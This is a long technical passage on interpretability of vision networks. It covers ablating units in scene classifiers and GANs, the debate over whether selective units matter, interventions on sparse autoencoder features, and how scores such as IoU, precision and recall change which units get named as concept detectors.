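In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, and looked for the units in its last convolutional layer needed to recognize each kind. For the class "ski resort", they set each of the layer's 512 units to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units using training photographs and measured the effect of removing groups of units using separate photographs, which avoids the overfitting that made the genetic search hard to judge.

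The four highest-ranked units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units set to zero | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units shows that they are necessary, and keeping only those 20 shows that they are enough. The results are similar for the other classes. On average, accuracy fell to 53.0% without a class's 20 most important units, and fell by only 3.6% without the other 492.

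Other classes also depend on the group, however. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and since the test set has the same number of photographs for each of the 365 classes, the changes in their accuracies must add up to a loss of about 256 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so the rest must come from other classes, presumably ones that also involve snow or trees. This fits the study's finding that the units with the best IoU scores tended to be important to many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none matched concepts less well.

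The main comparison is between the most and the least important units, with no random group of 20. The researchers chose the least important units because switching them off does little damage, so this comparison makes the effect of the most important units look larger than a random group would. Still, general disturbance can't explain why the network lost almost all its ability to recognize ski resorts while its average accuracy barely changed.

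Adversarial attacks provide evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. They alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the network misclassify it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and units for beds, heads and sofas responded in places where there were none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were those that ablation had ranked as most important to the true and false classes.

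### Removing trees and adding doors

Ablating units in a classifier can visibly change only the label, but ablating them in an image generator can change the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture, layer by layer. A tree unit in a GAN is active before any tree has been drawn, so it can't be detecting one. It may help to draw the tree, or it may only be active when other units draw it.

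The researchers scored each unit by IoU against the trees that a segmentation model found in the finished picture. They then looked for a set of units that controls the trees. For a set U and a class c, they defined the average causal effect as

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here x_i is the picture with the units forced on, x_a is the same picture with the units set to zero, and s_c is 1 where the segmentation model detects the class and 0 elsewhere. The average is over many pictures and positions. To force a unit on, the program sets it to k, its typical value at places where the class is present.

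There are too many sets of 20 among 512 units to try them all, so the program gives each unit u a dial α_u between 0 and 1 and turns all the dials gradually. If r_u is the unit's own activation, the two versions of the picture use

$$\text{off: } (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u \qquad\qquad \text{on: } \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u$$

When α_u is 1, the unit is fully off in one version and fully on in the other, and when α_u is 0, the unit is unchanged in both. The search starts with each α_u proportional to the unit's IoU, then adjusts the values to make the causal effect large while penalizing large values of α_u. It keeps the 20 units with the highest values. Unlike a ranking of single units, this search measures the units' combined effect.

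Switching off such sets in a generator of conference rooms erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that some objects are essential to a scene, since a conference room needs chairs and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. Another possible explanation is that too few units were switched off. A dining-room generator had 31 units that matched tables or their parts, and a living-room generator had 65 for sofas. If the conference-room generator has as many for chairs, removing 20 leaves a good part of the group working.

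Tree units can also be chosen by IoU alone. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and the walls and windows that the trees had hidden became visible.

The 2018 experiments forced on 20 units associated with doors at a single position in the layer's map. If that position was on a building, a door appeared, and its size, material and angle suited the wall. An existing door could become larger. Although the units had the same values each time, doors appeared most readily where there was a window or brickwork, and never in the sky or on a tree.

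The researchers traced the signal through the network to the picture. The change grew from layer to layer up to the twelfth, and it affected the later layers more on buildings than in trees or sky. So the 20 units signal that a door should be drawn, and later layers combine that signal with its surroundings. The study left open how those layers suppress the signal where a door doesn't fit. A failed insertion therefore doesn't prove that a group was wrongly selected, because the 20 door units would seem to have no effect if they were tested only in the sky.

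In the same study, a person looked at the images that most strongly activated each unit and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units that seemed to cause smudges and other visible faults. The researchers measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better ones. Switching off the 20 units lowered it from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off. However, the test pictures strongly activated the faulty units, and the random units may have been much less active on them.

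### Do selective units matter?

It seems natural that a unit with a strong preference for one class should matter more than a unit without one. Morcos and colleagues found otherwise. They measured preference with a selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's mean response to its preferred class and μ_rest its mean response to all the others. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

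Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose over all test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in error, with a correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to raise the error less. This correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, switching off selective units did no more harm than switching off others. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

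In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, those two losses lower the average by (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

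For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point for every unit. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the original finding that removing more selective units hurt overall accuracy less. For the worst-hit class, however, removing more selective units did more harm. The apparent contradiction between the two studies therefore comes from averaging over classes.

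The loss in the worst-hit class needs a baseline because it is the largest of 365 changes. Suppose removing a unit turned 5% of the answers in every class from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, at random. With this study's 200 test photographs per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose six or seven percentage points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far larger than that, but a loss of 10 is less impressive. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer, as in the earlier test of whether single units are special, and removing random mixtures of units instead of single units. The worst-hit class then lost less, even though its loss was again the largest of 365 changes.

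They also built a group for each scene, at each step adding the unit whose removal lowered that scene's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered the scene's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups made almost no difference.

The same distinction explains a result from Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020). In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, they deleted single units from AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, deleting more selective units tended to raise the overall error less (correlation −0.43), and deleting some selective units even lowered it. The changes were tiny. Deleting the selective unit they gave as an example lowered the error by 0.051%, and deleting a typical unit raised it by about the same amount.

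Kanda and colleagues then examined the 597 units that were both selective and apparently harmful. Deleting one of these typically raised the error on the category it preferred and lowered the error on the others. The lower error on the others follows from the selection, because they had chosen units whose deletion lowered the total error, and 999 of the 1,000 categories are "others". The higher error on the preferred category is informative, and it agrees with the class-by-class results from scene networks. When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, networks that kept a mixture of selective and less selective units did best.

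Averaging doesn't explain everything in this dispute. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place, which removing units from a finished network can't settle. They added the average selectivity of all units, μ_SI, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

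A negative α discourages selectivity, and a positive α encourages it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. When selectivity was discouraged, it also fell in the most selective mixtures of units that Leavitt and Morcos found. This suggests that the networks didn't simply move their selectivity into mixtures, where the index can't measure it.

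This is compatible with the youth hostel result, because an ordinary AlexNet relies on its bed unit to recognize youth hostels but a differently trained network could manage without one. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding batch normalization or dropout spread the information about each class over more units, so removing any single unit did less harm. The groups one finds in a network therefore depend partly on how it was trained.

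The dispute is also less relevant to objects and parts, because all these indices measure preference for the network's output classes. A lamp unit in a scene network is selective for an object that is not one of those classes, and Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure this kind of selectivity.

### Redundant units and indirect damage

A group can represent a concept even if removing it doesn't change the network's answer. Suppose a network's score for "kitchen" comes entirely from two stove units that add 3 each, and the strongest rival scene scores 2. Removing a group that contains only one of these units lowers the "kitchen" score from 6 to 3, so the network still answers "kitchen".

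| Switched off | Score for "kitchen" | Strongest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | kitchen |
| First stove unit | 3 | 2 | kitchen |
| Second stove unit | 3 | 2 | kitchen |
| Both | 0 | 2 | the rival |

If importance is measured by whether the answer changes, each unit on its own has an importance of zero. A ranking of single ablations would put both at the bottom, and so would a search that adds one unit at a time, because neither gives any benefit at the first step. Leavitt and Morcos make this objection to single-unit ablation in general. They cite work in which selective units seemed unimportant when removed individually but important when removed cumulatively.

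The problem affects the ski-resort experiment less than its ranking suggests. With the top 20 units switched off, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts, so the remaining 492 units held no adequate backup. If accuracy had stayed high, the reason could have been either that the later layers ignored the 20 units or that other units did the same job. Forcing the units on can help to distinguish these explanations, because if the network's answer changes to "ski resort", the later layers do respond to the group.

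Conversely, removing a unit can harm a class that the unit doesn't represent. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a bedroom with wooden furniture, and "bedroom" scores 5. "Hospital room" would score 6, but a unit for wood subtracts 2, leaving it at 4. Removing the wood unit raises "hospital room" back to 6 and changes the network's answer, although the unit contributes nothing to the "bedroom" score and responds just as well to wooden boats.

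Milder cases occur in real networks. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to signs on a white background from an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. This most impaired the classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, all of which tend to carry lettering. Selecting "ambulance units" by how much their removal impairs ambulance classification would therefore include this unit. The face units in the previous section, whose removal impaired the classification of seat belts, are another example.

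Zhou and colleagues also tested how well a unit's match with labelled concepts predicts the class most affected by switching the unit off. A simple classifier learned the relationship from three scene-trained AlexNets and predicted the right class for 38.7% of the units in two others. That is far better than chance with 365 classes, but the classifier was still wrong for most units. Because matching measures what a unit responds to and ablation measures its effect on classification, a group selected by one method needs checking with the other.

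### Intervening on sparse features

Most of the experiments so far removed whole units from convolutional networks. Since 2025, much of the work has moved to vision transformers and sparse autoencoder features. Setting one feature to zero changes many units at once, each in proportion to its weight in that feature.

Removing a feature found by an autoencoder needs an additional control, because an autoencoder never rebuilds a layer's activations perfectly, and passing them through it can lower accuracy even if no feature is removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design that separates the effect of rebuilding from the effect of removing a feature in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. It compares removing the chosen feature with removing a random feature and with rebuilding the activations without removing any feature. It also removes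 the chosen feature in two ways, once only at the position where it is strongest and once at all 49 positions of the map.

In a vision transformer, suppressing a single feature can be enough to disable a class. *SALVE* (2025) reports that weakening the dominant feature for "church" brought accuracy on churches close to zero and left the other classes largely intact. This effect is more complete than any Zhou and colleagues got from a single unit. Features can still be redundant. *SALVE* also notes that other features may contribute to a class's score, so suppressing one isn't guaranteed to disable every class.

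Attention also lets a feature fire on one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this in CLIP by restoring an image's patches, most important first, and recording how quickly the feature recovered. Ranking patches by attribution, which traces the feature's value back to the patches that produced it, restored the feature much faster than ranking them by the feature's own activation map. The advantage was modest for features that depend only on their immediate surroundings.

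In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) turn the altered activations back into a picture, which makes the method similar to the GAN experiments. They focus on features that activate in the same places but represent different things. For example, one feature may represent whether a bird's plumage has a pattern and another how dense the pattern is, but the two features' top images and heatmaps look nearly the same.

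To change feature k at a patch, they add only the difference that the change makes,

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

where h is the patch's original list of activations, z_k the feature's value and w_k its direction. With γ = 1 nothing changes, and with γ = 0 the feature disappears. A negative γ pushes the patch in the opposite direction, much as the suppression of face units in Topo-Omni did. Because h stays in the formula, the autoencoder's reconstruction error never enters. The program changes only the patches that hold most of the feature's activation, and a separate decoder then draws the result.

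Gu and colleagues tested whether the pictures help by asking a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. They tested 1,000 features with five pairs of photographs each, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy for features of DINOv3. NABirds and CUB are two collections of bird photographs.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
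|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with altered pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with altered pictures | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures improve predictions by one or two points for birds and cars, where categories differ in small details, but make them worse on ImageNet. For a second network, SigLIP 2, they help a little on all four collections. Ordinary photographs with weak activations help considerably more than the altered pictures, and they don't have to be generated. The decoder may also be part of the difficulty, because a decoder that has learned to draw natural pictures may fill in details that the feature doesn't specify, as the generator did when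 it fitted each door to its wall.

The same study selects groups of features by their estimated effect. A feature at the transformer's extra position has no patches of its own to alter, so the program calculates how sensitive it is to each patch feature k. If q_{p,k} is the sensitivity at patch p and z_{p,k} the value of the patch feature there, the score is

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\,q_{p,k} \right|$$

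so a patch feature ranks highly only if it is both present in the image and influential. The top-scoring features form the group, and the program shifts the patches along their combined directions. Gu and colleagues report that this changes the target feature more consistently than following the raw sensitivities of all the activations. The members of such a group can have quite different activation maps, so a search for features that fire in the same places would have missed some of them.

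## How the choice of score changes which units are selected

Most of the methods so far score each unit and keep those above a cut-off, so the group they select depends on the score. For example, in a collection of 100,000 photographs, 100 of which show a windmill, a unit might fire on 5,000 photographs, including 90 of those with a windmill.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
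| Accuracy | (90 + 94,990) / 100,000 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 90 / 5,000 | 0.018 |
| IoU | 90 / (5,000 + 100 − 90) | 0.018 |

IoU here counts whole photographs instead of pixels. Accuracy is the share of photographs in which the unit either fires when there is a windmill or does not fire when there is none. The unit would be in the windmill group if selected by recall or accuracy, but not by precision or IoU.

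Accuracy is a poor score here, because a unit that never fires would be right about 99.9% of these photographs. Choosing between the other scores is harder. The unit misses only ten windmills, and a photograph on which it fires is 18 times as likely as a random one to show a windmill, but about 98 of every 100 photographs on which it fires don't show one.

### Scoring AlexNet's units in several ways

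Real units can look just as different under different scores. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues ran ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 233 units in the fifth convolutional layer, 2,738 in the first fully connected layer and 2,239 in the second, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the concepts. These were their main measures:

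| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does (yes or no) |
| Top-60 precision | Largest share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class |
| Selectivity index | (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), as in the ablation experiments |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class |
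| Maximum informedness | Highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and thresholds |

Among images that don't contain the class, specificity is the share that don't activate the unit. The windmill unit has an informedness of 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85.

No unit was localist, but top-60 precision and the selectivity index made many units look highly selective. In the second fully connected layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had an index above 0.9. Recall at perfect precision never exceeded 0.08. The unit with this recall responded most to monarch butterflies and had a top-60 precision of 0.97, but 92% of the monarch photographs activated it less than at least one photograph of something else did.

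The precision of another monarch unit depends heavily on the threshold. Of its 60 strongest activations, 59 are for monarchs, a precision of 98%. But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 activations includes only 5% of them, and 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. At the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the unit's firings were on something other than monarchs. Every unit they tested had at least 96% wrong firings at its own highest-informedness threshold. They also report a figure above 99% for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, but that is slightly too high, because with 1,241 monarchs among 721,536 photographs, an informedness of 0.91 allows at most about 98%.

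Units can easily score high on the selectivity index because it compares averages. An index of 0.9 means the unit's mean activation on its preferred class is 19 times its mean on all other classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the other 999 still account for 999 / (999 + 19), or 98%, of the unit's total activation. The index can also be too strict. Morcos and colleagues, who introduced it for these networks, note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

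Selecting units by what people see in synthetic images gives yet another set. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 images, each generated to activate one unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. More than 80% of the viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the fifth layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. Everyone who saw the panel for one fifth-layer unit saw dogs in it, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever. But the selectivity index gave the unit's preferred class as "monitor", so the two measures would put it in different groups.

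The units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks had top-60 precisions of 0.0, 0.27 and 0.53, counting images from any of ImageNet's three bus classes as correct. The most precise unit, from a scene-trained VGG-16, had a mean activation of 157.6 on buses and 15.2 on everything else. Part of the disagreement between the two scores may come from the labels, since Network Dissection counts a bus anywhere in a photograph, while ImageNet's class label covers only the main subject.

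Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that a unit might reasonably earn the name if it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. If H is the number of hits, M the misses and F the false alarms, this implies

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{H}{H+M+F} > \frac{1}{3}$$

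because H is larger than each of the other two. Network Dissection's cut-off is 0.04, and the best unit in MIT CSAIL's list for the fifth layer of AlexNet scores 0.19. The comparison is rough, since coarse activation maps lower an IoU based on pixels, but it shows how far apart two sensible uses of "detector" can be.

### What imperfect detectors can still do

A unit can detect an object part perfectly and still be a poor detector of every output class. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 classes of equal size, with wheels in every image of 40 classes and in no other images. A unit that fires on every image with a wheel and on no others would have a recall of 1 and an informedness of 0.96 for "sports car", one of the 40 classes, but 97.5% of its firings would be on other classes. Scores for AlexNet's units show a similar pattern. They are therefore good evidence that AlexNet lacks units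 dedicated to single ImageNet classes, but much weaker evidence about whether it has units for wheels, wings or fur.

A unit can also be useful without being reliable. The best bus unit's precision of 0.53 looks poor against a standard of 0.75, but buses make up only about 0.3% of ImageNet's classes, so its top images are about 177 times as likely as random ones to show a bus. Later layers can combine such a signal with others. For instance, a layer might contain three units like the windmill unit, whose errors are independent:

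| Units that must all fire | Windmills found | Other photographs | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,910 | 1.8% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 81 | 241 | 25% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 86% | 0.65 |

Three units that each score poorly on precision and IoU make a good detector together if the group counts as active only when all three fire. If any one firing is enough, precision falls to 0.7%. The assumption that the units are independent is also optimistic. If all three respond to crossed lines against a sky, they will make the same mistakes, and requiring all of them to fire will add little.

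In AlexNet, units that are weak individually can identify a class when combined. The output layer computes weighted sums of the 4,096 units in the second fully connected layer. Gale and colleagues kept only correctly classified photographs, so these sums gave the right class for every photograph in their study. Agrawal and colleagues measured how many units are needed to recognize each of the 20 object classes in PASCAL. In the same layer of an AlexNet trained further on those classes, a single unit gave half of the full performance for most classes, but reaching 90% of it took many more.

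If only a combination of units detects monarchs, it is wrong to call each unit a monarch detector, and a score that rates units one at a time can't identify the group.

### Testing the scores themselves

It is hard to judge how good a score is on units whose meaning is disputed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, instead changes the labels in a known way and checks whether the score changes.

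Existing scores can be put into a common framework in which each is a function of two lists. One list contains the unit's activation on each image, and the other records whether the concept is present there. Methods also differ in where the labels come from, whether the lists cover images or pixels, and which images they include, but these choices are separate from the score. The framework covers 18 scores and evaluation methods from 19 studies.

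The tests begin with the correct concept for a unit:

1. In the missing-labels test, a program deletes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. The result imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
2. In the extra-labels test, described earlier for scores based on top images, it doubles the number of labels at random. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog unit.

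The score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues count the share of units for which it falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the tests in eight settings, with output units, hidden units and trained combinations of units from image and language networks. They also simulated ideal units that match their concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for over 90% of the units in every test.

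The table shows the averages for the real units. Precision and recall are defined as before, which is the reverse of how the study defines them. AUC is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Name too broad |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Name too narrow |
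| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Both |
| Informedness, rescaled to 0–1 | 64.2% | 99.5% | Name too narrow |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100% | Name too narrow |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | Name too narrow |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% | Neither, if the concept is rare |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Neither |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Neither |

A result near 50% means that deleting labels raised the score about as often as it lowered it. Recall gives a result near 50% because random deletion removes the same proportion of labels from images that activate the unit as from images that don't. Informedness has a similar weakness, so a monarch unit can score 0.91 even though it nearly always fires on other things. Average precision, the score used in the genetic search for part detectors, failed only for ideal units whose concept appears in about half of the images.

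Random labels are an artificial error, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with broader and narrower categories from WordNet and got similar results. When they replaced a class with the next broader category, IoU fell for 99.8% of a vision transformer's 1,000 output units, but precision fell for none of them.

Passing is a minimum requirement, and a score that passes can still work better in some cases than in others. In the missing-labels test, IoU fell for only 57% of the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, possibly because the firing threshold was strict. A unit that fires on only 5% of its scene's photographs, and on no others, has an IoU of 0.05. Deleting half of the labels lowers this to about 0.048 on average, and chance differences in which labels are deleted can easily hide such a small drop.

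The researchers also tested each score on units whose correct names they knew, checking whether it ranked the correct pairings of unit and name above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, recall 0.80 and precision 0.67. Correlation may do better because it uses the whole range of activations, while IoU reduces each one to firing or not firing. But most of the units tested were output units, so this ordering of the scores may not hold for hidden units.

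### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that few images show the concept. This table shows how much four scores fall for an ideal unit when half of the labels disappear:

| Images with the concept | IoU | Accuracy | AUC | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
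| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

If 100 of 100,000 photographs show a windmill, deleting half of the windmill labels adds 50 photographs to the nearly 100,000 without a windmill label. A perfect windmill unit still fires on those 50, but they barely change its average over the whole unlabeled set. IoU ignores photographs where the unit doesn't fire and the concept isn't labeled, so the number of such photographs doesn't affect the score.

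The real units show the same effect. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran the missing-labels test on a collection of bird photographs, using only features that appear in at least 5% of the images, AUC fell for every unit. On ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, it fell for only 21% of the output units.

Balanced test sets can hide how often a unit fires on other things. If the invented unit were shown 100 photographs with windmills and 100 without, it would fire on 90 of those with windmills and about five of the others. Its precision on this test set would be 95%, and a localizer would give it a d′ of about 3.3, but its precision in the whole collection is 1.8%.

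Both label tests can also be run on that unit:

| Score | Original labels | Half deleted | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.0180 | 0.0090 | 0.0190 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.475 |
| Accuracy | 0.9508 | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| IoU | 0.0180 | 0.0090 | 0.0186 |

Here even IoU rises when the extra labels arrive. The unit fires on about 5% of the photographs without windmills, so about five of the 100 extra labels land on firings. Five more hits are a large addition to 90, while the 95 misses barely enlarge a union of 5,010. According to the formulas in Oikarinen and colleagues' analysis, this happens whenever

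$$\frac{\text{wrong firings}}{\text{correct silences}} > \mathrm{IoU}$$

For the invented unit, the left side is 4,910 / 94,990, or 0.052. A unit in Network Dissection is active on only about 0.5% of the pixels, which keeps the ratio below 0.01, so this problem doesn't affect any unit above the 0.04 cut-off.

### A wheel unit named "car"

With parts, a name that is too broad or too narrow is an easy mistake to make. Consider 10,000 photographs, 400 of which show a car, with the wheels visible in 200 of these and nowhere else. One unit fires exactly on the photographs with wheels and another exactly on those with cars. With the right names, both get a perfect 1 on every score below. The wrong names give these values:

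| Score | Wheel unit named "car" | Car unit named "wheel" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Difference of means | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Naming units from their top images relies on precision, so it can put the wheel unit in the car group. Massidda and Bacciu's ranking by recall can put the car unit in the wheel group, and so can a contrast between photographs with and without wheels. The selectivity index allows both mistakes. It would also do badly in the label tests, because extra labels leave an ideal unit's index at exactly 1, and missing labels hardly change it if the concept is rare.

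IoU and correlation penalise names that are too broad and names that are too narrow by the same amount, so neither score shows which mistake occurred. Precision and recall can be used together to tell them apart. High precision with low recall suggests that the name is too broad, and low precision with high recall suggests that it is too narrow. Low values for both suggest the wrong concept or a polysemantic unit. A polysemantic unit can also look like a unit whose name is too narrow. For example, if a unit fires on every wheel, phone and ruler, and equally often on each type of object, the name "wheel" has a recall of 1 and a precision of a third.

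With outlines, both wrong names score much lower. If wheels cover a twentieth of the cars' area, each wrong name has an IoU of 0.05, which is still just above Network Dissection's cut-off. Network Dissection keeps units out of the wrong groups by giving each unit only its best label, but this fails if nobody has labelled wheels.

Tests on generated pictures favour names that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these tests treat the pictures made for a name as positive examples and ordinary photographs as negative ones, even though some of the photographs also show the concept, so the labels are incomplete. Researchers usually score these tests with AUC or a difference of means. Both scores are insensitive to missing labels, which makes them usable here, but for the same reason they don't penalise a narrow name. This may be part of the reason why LINE selected "weightlifting"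 over "table-based exercise". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated pictures and precision on real ones with human raters, then combining the two into an F1 score, which passed both tests.

The choice of score also depends on what the group is for. When an experiment switches off every unit that might help the network detect wheels, wrongly including a unit does less harm than missing one. An explanation of why the network called a photograph "car", however, needs high precision.

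For scenes, the choice of score sometimes makes no difference. If stoves appear in every photograph of a kitchen and in no other photographs, "kitchen" and "stove" have identical whole-image labels, so every score gives both names the same value.

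## How the probe images and chance affect the selection

Even a sound score only measures how a unit responds to the probe images, the photographs that a researcher runs through the network. The same unit can get a different name if the researcher uses a different collection. Chance can also change the name, because a program that compares a unit with a thousand concepts has many opportunities to find an accidental match.

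### One network, two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to the same scene-trained ResNet-18, first with 19,733 photographs from ADE20K and then with 10,103 from PASCAL. Network Dissection scores units against labelled pixels. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names in the two runs. The table shows five units, of which the first two kept a similar name.

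| Unit | Name from ADE20K | IoU | Name from PASCAL | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |

Units 239 and 446 would form a pool table group with ADE20K, but with PASCAL one would join the horse group and the other the TV group. These units could be polysemantic, but a unit usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off for the name from the other collection. Unit 384 may simply respond to round shapes, which both washing machines and bicycles have.

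The collections differ greatly in content. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the PASCAL photographs (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of the ADE20K photographs (about 100).

Weighted combinations of units changed even more. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a direction for each of 32 concepts, once on ADE20K and once on PASCAL. Both versions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on PASCAL. But the average cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Many directions in a layer with hundreds of units can separate the same photographs, so both versions can be valid without either being the only way to detect the concept.

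Slight changes to the photographs can also change the names that units receive. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added slight random noise to the probe images without changing the network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed the names of up to 28% of the units in the deeper layers. Many of these units probably had two names with nearly equal scores, and the guaranteed search for logical formulas also found such near-ties.

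### Choosing a name as learning in reverse

Naming a unit means searching through human labels for some that match it, much as training a network means searching through possible networks for one that matches human labels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this parallel to apply results from learning theory. A name can fit a unit better on the probe images than it does in general, just as a network can do better on its training images than on new ones.

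Let s be the true score of a name, over all images of the kind in the collection, and ŝ the score measured on n of them. If the score is accuracy and someone fixes the name in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$P\big(|\hat s - s| \ge r\big) \le 2e^{-2nr^2}$$

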